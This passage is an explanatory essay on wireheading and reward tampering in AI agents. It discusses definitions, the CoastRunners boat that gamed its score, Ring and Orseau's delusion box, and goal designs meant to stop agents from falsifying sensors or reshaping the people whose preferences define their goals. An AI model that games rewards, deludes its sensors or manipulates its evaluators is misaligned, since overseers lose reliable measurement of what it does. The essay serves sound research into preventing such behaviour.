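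People have built something like a medium-sized dome. In 2017, officials in the Chinese city of Xinyu cleared the air around a pollution monitoring station with mist cannons, large machines that spray liquid to disperse fine particles. *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data* (Zheng, 2018) reports that, according to the environment ministry, local leaders felt under pressure about their air quality assessment and wanted better readings. The authorities punished officials in two cities. Yet many cities, including Beijing, use the same machines to reduce pollution over a small area, and anyone standing near the Xinyu station presumably breathed cleaner air.

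China's 2015 rules on falsified monitoring data, the *环境监测数据弄虚作假行为判定及处理办法*, define tampering as deliberate interference with monitoring that distorts the data. Their examples include blocking or spraying that disturbs a sampling inlet or the "surrounding local environment". This prohibits small domes, but the rules do not specify how far from the inlet the local environment extends.

A case from Xi'an, summarised in the environmental law database InforMEA, required no such judgement. The defendants had repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into a station's air samplers. The court treated the samplers as an integral part of the monitoring system and sent five people to prison in 2017. The yarn changed how the samplers handled the air, whereas the mist changed the air and left the instruments working normally. Officials treated both as tampering, and both would count as tampering under Armstrong's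 definition, but only the mist raises the question of how large an area must be treated before the treatment counts as cleaning the city.

### What counts as narrow

Armstrong's definition relies on the word "narrow" to separate wireheading from other failures under Goodhart's law. He applies it to teaching to the test, in which a school aims at exam results and neglects the wider education the exam is meant to measure. He says this is usually not wireheading, because the school drills pupils in skills and has them memorise facts, which teachers would do anyway.

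That verdict seems right, because the teaching raises the score by improving what the pupils know, which the exam is supposed to measure. A school that altered the answer sheets would get the same score without improving what they know. The size of the channel has little to do with the difference, since an exam is very narrow, with a few hours of questions standing in for years of schooling.

His other test is a boat in the computer game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent to play the game, expecting the score to reflect how well it raced. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still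 scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Armstrong doubts that this is wireheading, because the agent's world is small and going round hitting targets is roughly what the designers meant it to do. He adds that the same behaviour would look more like wireheading in a richer game such as SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect the development of a whole city. A player who scored highly there by going round in circles would be exploiting something narrow compared with the goal.

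The SimCity version exposes a weakness in Armstrong's criterion: unlike the distinction between gaming and tampering, it makes the verdict depend on how rich the rest of the game is. In both games the program awards points exactly as written and the agent alters nothing that produces the score, so the agent is gaming rather than tampering. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to a fault in the reward itself, because the points for targets were meant to help the agent learn to race but changed which strategy was best.

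A channel can also be wide. A national census collects a form from every household, so the measuring system is about as large as the population it measures. An agent that persuaded everybody to lie on the form would be tampering in any ordinary sense, but it would not be manipulating anything much smaller than its target. Measuring equipment is often narrow because people build instruments to be smaller and cheaper than the things they measure, but narrowness doesn't seem to be what makes interference with the equipment tampering.

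In a comment on Armstrong's definition, Tom Everitt says he has moved away from the term "wireheading". He instead divides reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits the reward process, and tampering, where the agent modifies it. He suggests that, in these terms, Armstrong's definition amounts to "tampering with goal measurement".

Everitt's scheme handles the boat more cleanly, and it also handles the census. It still depends on a goal, because the designer's intentions determine which modifications are acceptable. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) rely on goals in a similar way in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. They distinguish systems that satisfy the letter of a task from systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment, and they describe these categories as "somewhat overlapping".

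Another commenter, summarising Armstrong's post for a newsletter, questioned whether such a fuzzy category was worth having. The commenter did not expect any method to solve all of wireheading without also solving the other ways of gaming a specification. They made an exception for particular kinds of wireheading with clear distinguishing features, including reward tampering as Everitt's group defined it, but doubted that these would be the main source of risk from AI.

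### Weeds and errors

A boundary can depend on a goal and still be well defined. A weed, for example, is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. A poppy may be a weed in a wheat field but not in a flower bed, so a botanist couldn't identify weeds by studying the plants alone. But given what the farmer wants, it is a fact that the poppy in the wheat field is a weed. Similarly, whether a program's output is an error depends on what the program was for, and programmers who agree about its purpose can usually agree about the errors.

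Tampering seems to be relational in the same way. "The agent tampered" is short for "the agent interfered with a certain channel as a measure of a certain target." Once the technician and the forecaster say which target they mean, they have no dispute, because both can agree that pumping air into the chamber would ruin the barometer as a measure of the weather but wouldn't ruin the calibration.

Whether the AI is wireheading depends on the designers' goal, and an observer can be wrong about that goal as about any other fact. An observer who saw the AI trick the inspector, and assumed that the designers had wanted an honest test, would be mistaken about what they wanted. The title of Armstrong's first post, which places wireheading in the eye of the beholder, is therefore a little misleading, because it implies that any observer's verdict is as good as any other's.

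The boundary therefore depends on a goal, but it can be a matter of fact once someone fixes that goal. Designers often haven't fixed it. Armstrong's definition allows G to be implicit, and an implicit goal may not determine the answer in a case that nobody thought about. A gardener who has never considered clover may not know whether the clover in the lawn is a weed, and studying the clover won't help. A designer who asked for "higher air pressure" may never have decided whether the air inside buildings counts. If an agent then turns up the ventilation around an indoor barometer, there may be no fact yet about whether it has tampered, however much anyone knows about the building, the barometer and the agent.

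## The view that the boundary is a choice of description

Even a designer with a definite goal has to decide where the agent stops. Suppose the pressure agent is a program that runs a gas valve and a mechanical arm, and the arm is squeezing the barometer. The agent is tampering if the arm is part of it, but only working with a faulty instrument if the arm is part of the weather station. Some researchers argue that physics can't settle which description is right because it contains no input or output channels, so someone has to choose a boundary and label what crosses it as sensing or acting.

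*Cartesian agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) points out that a human being is one collection of atoms in the physical universe, and that the atoms inside a person are the same type of thing as the atoms outside.

### A world made of robot parts

Botworld is a simulated world in which agents and their surroundings consist of the same parts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) released it with a report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Its documentation presents it as a concrete setting for studying embedded agents that modify themselves.

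*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) is code for a grid of squares that hold robots and items. Each robot has a frame that limits how much it can carry, a processor that limits how many instructions it can run at each step, and memory registers that hold its program and data. Frames, processors and registers also lie on the ground with the cargo. A robot can combine one frame, one processor and some registers into a new robot and choose what the new robot's memory contains. If one robot destroys another, the destroyed robot breaks into the same kinds of parts, with its registers blank.

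A robot can also inspect another robot, which copies the target's memory into the inspector's input. A robot's program can therefore affect the world by being read, even if the robot never issues a command. *Exploring Botworld* says Botworld's designers wanted simple versions of such cases, including an agent that spreads itself over several machines, because existing theories of AI often handle them clumsily.

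In Botworld, a programmer could have one robot count the cargo in its square and store the count in a register. Another robot could raise the count by bringing more cargo, or by destroying the counting robot and rebuilding it from the same parts with a program that stores a higher number. Under Botworld's rules, both are cases of robots handling items, and no line of the code marks the counting robot as a measuring instrument.

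But Botworld does have channels of a sort, because at each step its rules write a robot's sensory input into one particular register and read the robot's next command from another. A register on the ground becomes a sensor when a robot builds it into the right position. The game also keeps its score outside the grid, adding up the value of everything carried by the robots in a player's home square with a price list that no robot can reach. Botworld's laws specify a sensor and protect the score, whereas an agent's designer in the real world can't rely on either.

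### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, developed a way to describe agents that makes the choice of boundary explicit. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a Cartesian frame as one way of dividing a set of possible worlds between an agent and an environment. It consists of a set *A* of ways the agent could be, a set *E* of ways the environment could be, and a function that takes each pair (*a*, *e*) to a world, written *a*·*e*. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each element of *A*, a column for each element of *E*, and a world in each cell. Many different frames can describe the same set of worlds.

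In Garrabrant's simplest example, the agent carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the environment provides rain or sun. That makes two rows, two columns and four worlds. The definitions of what the agent can do refer to events, which are sets of worlds such as "the agent has an umbrella":

- The agent can *ensure* an event if at least one of its options makes the event happen whatever the environment does. A whole row of the table then lies inside the event.
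- It can *prevent* an event if a whole row lies outside it.
- It can *control* an event if it can both ensure it and prevent it.
- It can *observe* an event if, for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, it has an option that leads to the same world as *a*₀ when the event happens and to the same world as *a*₁ when it doesn't.

The agent in the example controls whether it has an umbrella. It can't observe the rain, because neither of its options depends on the weather. If it can look outside first, it has two more options, carrying the umbrella only in rain or only in sun. With these four options, it can observe the rain.

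Slides from Garrabrant's 2020 talk *Cartesian Frames* include a theorem that no event is both observable and controllable in the same frame, provided the environment has at least one option. To prove this, suppose the agent controls an event, and pick any option *e* for the environment. Under *e*, the agent has an option *a*₀ that makes the event happen and an option *a*₁ that prevents it. If the agent could also observe the event, it would have an option that matches *a*₁ when the event happens and *a*₀ when it doesn't. Under *e*, this option would prevent the event if it happened and make it happen if it didn't, which is impossible.

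Similarly, if an agent can both observe and ensure an event, the event was inevitable. So an agent that can guarantee a high reading can't also observe whether the reading is high, unless the reading was bound to be high anyway.

The theorem is consistent with people looking at a thermostat and then changing it, because they observe the setting at one time and control it at a later time. Similarly, an agent could observe the barometer's reading at noon and control its reading at one o'clock. Garrabrant takes the theorem as a hint that frames contain something like an order in time, in which an agent observes facts that come before the ones it controls.

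### The barometer in two frames

The agent with the valve and the arm can be described by at least two frames. Suppose the pressure is high if the weather makes it high or the agent releases gas. The reading is high if the pressure is high or the arm is squeezing the barometer. The weather, the valve and the arm each have two states, so there are eight possible worlds.

In what we call the outside frame, the arm and the barometer belong to the environment. The agent can release gas or hold it, and the environment has four options, one for each combination of weather and arm. In the inside frame, the arm and the barometer belong to the agent, which has four options, and the environment has two, one for each kind of weather.

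| Frame | Agent's option | Ensures high pressure? | Ensures a high reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Release gas | Yes | Yes |
| Outside | Hold gas | No | No |
| Inside | Release gas, leave barometer alone | Yes | Yes |
| Inside | Release gas, squeeze barometer | Yes | Yes |
| Inside | Hold gas, leave barometer alone | No | No |
| Inside | Hold gas, squeeze barometer | No | Yes |

Only the option in the last row guarantees a high reading without guaranteeing high pressure, and it exists only in the inside frame. The agent in the outside frame can guarantee a high reading only by releasing gas, which also guarantees high pressure.

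Whether the arm is squeezing also plays a different role in each frame. In the inside frame, the agent controls it. In the outside frame, the agent doesn't control it but could observe it if we let the agent see the arm, which would give it the options of releasing gas only when the arm is squeezing or only when it isn't.

The choice of frame affects whether a false reading counts as tampering or as a fault, but not whether the reading is false. Both frames include the world where the weather is poor, the valve is shut and the arm is squeezing. In that world the reading is high and the pressure is low, so the reading is false in either frame. The frames differ in whether the agent can bring that world about.

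The verdicts in the table also depend on which possibilities the describer includes. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella example, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. No option avoids the meteor, so the agent no longer controls anything. Likewise, if we added a flood that might wreck the weather station, the agent could not ensure a high reading in either frame. Garrabrant has an operation for asking what the agent can ensure assuming there is no flood, but somebody still has to decide what to assume.

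Garrabrant argues that what an agent can observe also depends partly on how detailed the description is. If the description includes the memory cells that store the agent's policy, as a complete physical description would, two different policies never lead to exactly the same world. No policy can then copy the outcome of another, so under his definition of observation, an agent with more than one available policy can observe only events that are certain or impossible. An embedded agent that checks a barometer and acts on the result counts as observing the reading only if the description leaves out some of the differences inside the agent.

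### Agency and reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a choice of description. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making some other commitment, and they call a set of such commitments a reference frame.

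In Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The same difficulty arises in software, where a learning program might include its random number generator and every layer of its neural network, or only the last few layers. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* reports that quantities such as the best policy can change with the boundary.

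On this view, the source of an action also depends on how the situation is described. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Applying this distinction in general requires a causal model, and the result depends on which variables the model includes.

Goals are too easy to attribute to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be described as having 20 degrees as its goal, and a rock could be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, a reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to say which goals are meaningful.

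When a system follows a fixed rule that turns each input into an output, its output changes with its input, but the rule stays the same. Whether the system is adaptive depends on whether one cares about changes in its output or changes in its rule.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of reference point "arbitrary", which is stronger than their examples support. The zero reward function fits every behaviour, so it cannot predict what a system will do next, which is a good reason to reject it. With the fixed rule, two people who say which changes they mean will agree about whether those changes occur. The examples do show that questions about agency are incomplete until someone specifies a reference frame. Abel and colleagues describe their case as philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work. Their conclusion matters here because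 tampering requires an agent. If a description of the weather station contains no agent, the squeezed barometer in it does not count as tampering.

### An agent that explains its own actions

A related choice is whether the agent treats its own actions as free choices or as part of the world it is trying to explain. AIXI treats them as free choices. It estimates how likely each observation would be if it took a given action, but doesn't treat having taken that action as evidence about its environment. In joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, a hypothesis gains weight when it correctly predicts the agent's action, just as it does when it correctly predicts an observation.

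This difference explains why joint AIXI's predictions can fail for some sequences of actions in the environment that only echoes the actions. The original AIXI does not have this failure because, however long it has been acting, its predictions give the true sequence of observations at least some fixed positive probability.

This is weaker than it sounds as an argument about embedded agents in general. No computer program could generate the troublesome sequences of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that they introduced joint AIXI to illustrate failures, not as a good design. It adds that the combined behaviour of joint AIXI and its environment may fall outside the set of hypotheses that joint AIXI considers, so an agent that tries to include itself in its model of the world may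 have no hypothesis that fits.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed. It consults a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Consulting the oracle makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so the agent can be part of its own world. It also makes converting between the two ways of treating actions trivial. The choice of description that worsens joint AIXI's predictions does no harm here. However, reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power.

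### Better and worse frames

Even if physics doesn't supply a frame, some frames may predict much better than others. Suppose we watch the weather station for a hundred days. On a random half of them, the agent's reward depends on the barometer reading, and the arm squeezes the barometer on exactly those days. Someone who uses the outside frame and treats the arm as an unpredictable part of the environment needs a hundred separate facts to record what it did. With the inside frame, they can instead say that the agent squeezes the barometer when its reward depends on the reading.

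A defender of the outside frame could add a rule that the arm squeezes on reward days, which would fit the record equally well. We could separate the two accounts by rewiring the barometer so that squeezing it lowers the reading. If the arm serves an agent that wants high readings, it should stop squeezing once the agent has had a chance to learn about the change, whereas an arm that follows a timetable should continue.

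Kenton and colleagues apply the same kind of test to the mouse on ice. The test gives us a reason, independent of anyone's preferences, to put the arm inside the agent. A jammed spring that pressed on the barometer would fail the test, and we would be right to call the spring a fault in the instrument.

The test still depends on the choice of variables, and Abel and colleagues use this dependence as evidence for their view. An experimenter whose model contains only the weather, the valve and the reading cannot test the arm. But a poor choice of variables can produce failed predictions that lead to a better choice. In this case, the reading would be high on some days when the weather was poor and the valve was shut. The model can't explain this, so a competent experimenter would examine the barometer.

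It is less clear that this process always leads to a single best frame. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, give the example of a corporation, which can be one agent at one level of description and several at another, including a sales department and a finance department. Suppose the sales department inflates the figures it sends to the finance department. If the frame treats the sales department as the agent, it has corrupted somebody else's measurement, but if the frame treats the corporation as the agent, the corporation has misinformed itself. An auditor will predict more with the departmental frame, while a competitor who wants to predict the corporation's prices may do better treating it as one agent. Neither frame is a mistake that more data would correct.

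Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that one could develop the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, into a rule for selecting frames by how well they predict or explain. Garrabrant similarly hopes to separate the features of agency that survive a change of description from those that don't. A claim of tampering that held in every frame with good predictions would be much more secure than one that held in a single frame. The arm might meet that standard if every frame that left it out of the agent predicted badly, but the sales department wouldn't.

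Another proposal uses statistics to find the boundary. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, the inside gives you no further information about the outside. The idea comes from Bayesian inference. Supporters of the free-energy principle, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, use it to define the boundary between an agent and its environment. If such blankets are real features of the world, where an agent ends is not a matter of choice.

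*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) objects that this combines two different ideas. One is a modelling tool, which has good empirical support but can support only limited philosophical conclusions. The other is a real boundary in nature, which could support those conclusions more fully but requires strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, writes in a summary that conclusions about what really exists need additional metaphysical premises. A reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022), argues that a sharp division between the two readings hides a continuum.

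Even if Markov blankets are real, there are too many of them to determine where the world ends and measurement begins. In a simple chain from the atmosphere to the barometer, the data logger and the reward, the barometer's state separates the atmosphere from everything after it, because the atmosphere affects the logger only through the barometer. The logger's state separates the barometer from the reward in the same way. There is a statistical boundary at each link, but the statistics don't determine which one divides the world from the measurement. A forecaster will put that division between the atmosphere and the barometer, while an engineer testing the logger will put it one link later and treat the barometer as part of the world.

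## The view that an agent's goal can refer to the world directly

The forecaster and the engineer don't need to agree on where measurement begins if the agent has no reason to interfere with it. An agent that wants the atmosphere itself to be at high pressure gains nothing from a false reading, whichever link in the chain produced it. Several researchers have therefore tried to build the boundary into the agent's goal. Their agents maximise some feature of the world, as they model it, instead of a number they receive as input.

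A goal's *referent* is the thing the goal is about. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, the referent is the reward at the end of the measurement channel. The proposals differ in how far they move the referent back along the channel towards the atmosphere.

### The delusion box

The standard test for such proposals is the *delusion box*, from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box sits between an agent and the rest of its environment and lets the agent rewrite its own observations. Each action has two parts. One acts on the rest of the environment, which sends back an observation. The other is a small program that the box applies to that observation before the agent receives it. For the pressure agent, the box could stand for a false signal on the barometer's wire or an edited log.

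Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI that differ in what they try to maximise. The reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let *r* be its average reward if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box has an expected reward of at least *P* per step. Not using it has an expected reward of at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), since the reward can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better if *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, this means the agent does better by using the box whenever it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

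The goal-seeking agent gets credit once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the credit halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and forging the observations takes four, the agent will use the box even if it assigns a probability only slightly above 1 in 64 to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent gets credit for predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce something easy to predict.

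The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns little from a box that only repeats what the agent told it to output. Ring and Orseau argue, but do not fully prove, that an ideal agent of this kind won't use the box consistently. But this agent would be no use for controlling the weather, because it has no preference between high and low pressure. It avoids deceiving itself only because it wants surprises, and the inner environment supplies more of them than the box does.

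The other three agents care about what comes out of the box, and the box can output anything, so no signal in the channel is safe from manipulation.

### Judging the future by the present goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that protects the last part of the channel. A reinforcement learner predicts the number that its reward process will produce and plans to make the number large. Dewey's *observation-utility maximiser* instead contains a utility function *U*, which gives a value to any complete history *h* of actions and observations. It picks the action with the highest value of

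Σ *U*(*h*) × P(*h* | the history so far, the action),

where the sum runs over all the complete histories that might follow.

If this agent considers replacing *U* with a function that gives every history the top score, it evaluates the plan with its current *U*. If *U* rewards high barometer readings, and the replacement would lead the agent to stop pursuing them, the plan scores badly. The agent also gains nothing by overwriting a reward counter, because the calculation doesn't use the counter.

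The agent can still interfere with its sensors. *U* takes observations as its input, so a history of high readings can score equally well whether the agent raised the pressure of the atmosphere or pumped air into a dome. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent judges its observations by a fixed function, and it still uses the delusion box. Since Dewey's histories include actions, a designer could write a *U* that gives no credit for readings taken after the agent has switched on a pump, but would have to think of every such action in advance.

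Dewey also describes agents that are unsure which utility function is right and adjust the probability of each candidate as evidence comes in. *Value learners & wireheading* notes Dewey's point that, if the probabilities are well behaved, such an agent can't deliberately make one candidate more likely to be true. It adds that this helps only if we understand and trust the final function that the agent applies. An agent that starts with one utility function and a set of rules for updating it could still develop in surprising ways, some much like wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that an agent can use self-delusion either to satisfy a utility function directly or to shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy.

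### A goal defined over a model

To protect the sensors, Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defined utility in two stages. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the hidden states of the model. If *q* is the model, *h* the history so far and *z* a possible sequence of hidden states, the utility of the history is

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_*q*(*h*, *z*),

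where the sum runs over all the possible sequences *z*. The pressure agent would ask how likely it is, given everything it has seen and done, that the atmosphere is at high pressure. The barometer reading would count only as evidence.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden switch takes a new random value every four steps. The agent sees the switch through an observation that it can override, and it scores 1 each time its previous action matches the switch's current value. When the agent overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent learns to model the switch and the observation as separate variables. If the agent keeps watching the switch, it can predict the value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it keeps the override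 on, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to leave its observations alone.

Hibbard's other example gives the same result for a variable that the agent can't observe directly and has to infer from two others. He acknowledges that the agent's motive to observe depends on the environment being unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe.

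Both examples reward the agent for knowing something, whereas the pressure agent wants the pressure to be high whether or not it knows. The approach can still work for such an agent. Suppose it thinks high and low pressure are equally likely, and its barometer is right nine times out of ten. If it reads the barometer without squeezing it, it will end up either 90 percent or 10 percent confident that the pressure is high. The two results are equally likely, so its expected confidence is still 50 percent. If it squeezes the barometer and remembers doing so, the high reading gives it no evidence about the pressure, so its confidence stays at 50 percent and it gains nothing by squeezing.

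If the agent could squeeze the barometer and then erase its memory of the squeeze, its later self would see a high reading and be 90 percent confident that the pressure is high. Whether the agent would want to do this depends on which estimate its goal refers to. An agent with a *belief-based* goal wants its later self to be confident that the pressure is high, and the plan would raise that confidence by 40 percentage points. An agent that judges the plan by its present model would see that squeezing the barometer does not make high pressure more likely.

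The agent therefore has to judge outcomes with its present model, and it has to keep judging them this way. Hibbard proves that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict improvement won't change its utility function. But the proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. This assumption fails for an embedded agent, because a power surge, a technician or the agent's own arm could change its program and memory. Hibbard's design removes a motive for tampering with the sensors, but it doesn't protect the model and memories that the agent uses to judge outcomes.

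*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* states the central idea more formally by splitting each state of the world into an inner state and a self-delusion, which is whatever distorts the agent's view of the inner state. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself, while one that maximises reward gets the most reward from a delusion that fixes it at 1. The result is easy to accept once somebody has made the split, but the agent's behaviour depends on how the designer makes it. If the designer counts the air under a dome as part of the inner state, the agent will be willing to pressurise domes.

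### Using a word and mentioning it

In a 2017 post, *Stable Pointers to Value*, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, calls the problem that Dewey's agent solves the *easy problem* of wireheading. He compares it to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that Paris is a large city is using the word "Paris", while someone who says that "Paris" has five letters is mentioning it. Similarly, a reinforcement learner maximises "the function in the utility module", whatever that function is, so it can do well by installing an easier one, while an observation-utility maximiser uses the function that is there now.

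The *hard problem* arises when nobody can write the function down. A designer may only be able to point to it indirectly, for example as whatever would satisfy a certain person. The agent might then change the person into someone easier to satisfy. Protecting the line of code that refers to the person won't prevent this, since the agent can change the person without touching the code.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls a version of this "corrupting the reward generator". He proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another, so that people as they are now could judge a future in which the agent had altered them. This extends Dewey's idea of judging the future by a present standard, but the agent must learn that standard from people instead of finding it in its own code.

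Demski also describes a case in which an agent gains influence over its own utility function because it can't fully compute the function. We can illustrate this with a pressure agent whose utility is the result of a very long calculation. The calculation simulates a panel of meteorologists who decide what the weather should be like, and the panel consults a machine that reasons exactly as the agent does. Nobody can edit the formula, but the agent's way of reasoning helps determine the panel's answer, which the agent doesn't yet know. The agent may therefore be able to reason in a way that leads the panel to want something easy to achieve. It would then be shaping the standard by which it judges its plans without altering any sensors or code.

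In a comment, Demski divides the delusion box problem into an easy part and a hard part in the same way. Hibbard's examples seem to belong to the easy part. Each agent's goal is a short phrase, such as "the environment variable that is observed", that picks out exactly one variable in the model the agent learns. The examples are so small that identifying this variable takes no effort, and once the agent has identified it, the agent has no reason to use the box.

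### When the model changes

Hibbard calls such phrases *specifications*. In a realistic agent they might include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers, which an algorithm would match to structures in the model. He accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. A specification may also match several things, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard adds that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

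But a goal can also lose its referent when the agent's model improves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. De Blanc calls the set of states and things in a model its *ontology*. The agent faces an *ontological crisis* because its goal may no longer be well defined in its new ontology.

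An agent could avoid the crisis by having a goal about its inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc notes that AIXI does this, but he rejects the approach because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers want. The central difficulty for the view is that a goal about the world gives an agent less reason to tamper with its inputs than a goal about those inputs would, but it has to be translated whenever the agent's model changes.

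De Blanc's own method is to look for a translation between the two models that makes them behave as similarly as possible. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model would have predicted. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations.

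He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers a fifth. His program matches the two ends almost perfectly and splits the middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new middle position a utility of about one half. The old goal didn't specify a value for a position halfway between the second and third, so that number comes entirely from the method of translation.

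De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it is too slow for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, which an embedded agent can't take for granted.

### Pressure in a finer model

The same kind of crisis can arise with pressure. Suppose the agent has learned a coarse model from years of records taken in still, open air. The model has one number for the pressure at each place and two rules about it: the barometer reads the pressure, and the pressure equals the weight of the air overhead per unit of area. The agent's goal is to make the pressure number in its model as large as possible.

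The agent then learns a finer model, which consists of molecules that have positions and velocities but no pressure. The finer model does contain a *column weight*, which is the total weight of the molecules above each square metre, and an *impact force*, which is the average force with which molecules strike each square metre of a surface. In still, open air these are equal, because the air at the bottom has to hold up the air above it. Every record the agent has seen fits both.

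Now the agent seals a dome over the barometer and heats the air inside from 300 to 330 kelvin. If the volume is fixed, the impact force rises in proportion to the temperature, from 1000 to 1100 hectopascals. No air has entered, so the column weight is still equivalent to 1000 hectopascals. The agent has produced a false reading if "pressure" meant column weight, but if it meant impact force, the reading is correct and the agent has done what it was asked to do.

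The coarse model can't settle the matter, because its two rules conflict inside the dome. Translating pressure as impact force keeps the rule about the barometer and breaks the rule about the air overhead, while translating it as column weight does the opposite. Either translation also requires choosing an area and a length of time to average over. So even if an agent's goal is about the world and not its inputs, there may be no fact about whether heating the dome changes the world or only the measurement. The designer can settle this by specifying that the goal is about column weight, but only after noticing that column weight and impact force can differ.

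John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a similar difficulty between a person and an AI. People's values depend on *latent variables*, which are quantities in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from two worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. He would prefer the other world, but he probably wouldn't notice the difference in the pictures, so he would rank them about equally. An AI that learned to produce highly ranked pictures would not have learned what he cares about. To learn that, it would have to find out what in its own model, if anything, corresponds to the variables in his.

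### Natural latents

The best reply to these difficulties is that some concepts are bound to survive translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove this for a certain kind of latent variable. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same pair of observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may use quite different latent variables to explain them. The theorem assumes that:

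- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of values.
- In each agent's model, the latent variable explains everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Once you know its value, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that whichever latent variable Bob uses will determine hers if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that she could work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

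The theorem holds because Bob's variable carries everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal the value of Alice's variable, that value is among the things they have in common, so Bob's variable must carry it too. This condition is also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation, so if Alice's variable has to be recoverable from anything Bob might use, it must be recoverable from each of them.

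The theorem also covers cases that satisfy its conditions only approximately, as real cases usually do. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1000 and notes whether heads or tails is more common in each. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's result is only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about a batch's result.

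Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any moderately large portion of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one portion barely help us predict the details of another. If we also know the volume and the amount of gas, we can calculate the pressure from the temperature or the temperature from the pressure, so pressure is also a natural latent. An agent that moved from a coarse model of this gas to a molecular one wouldn't lose track of pressure, because any model that explained why separate portions of the gas resemble each other would contain enough information to calculate it.

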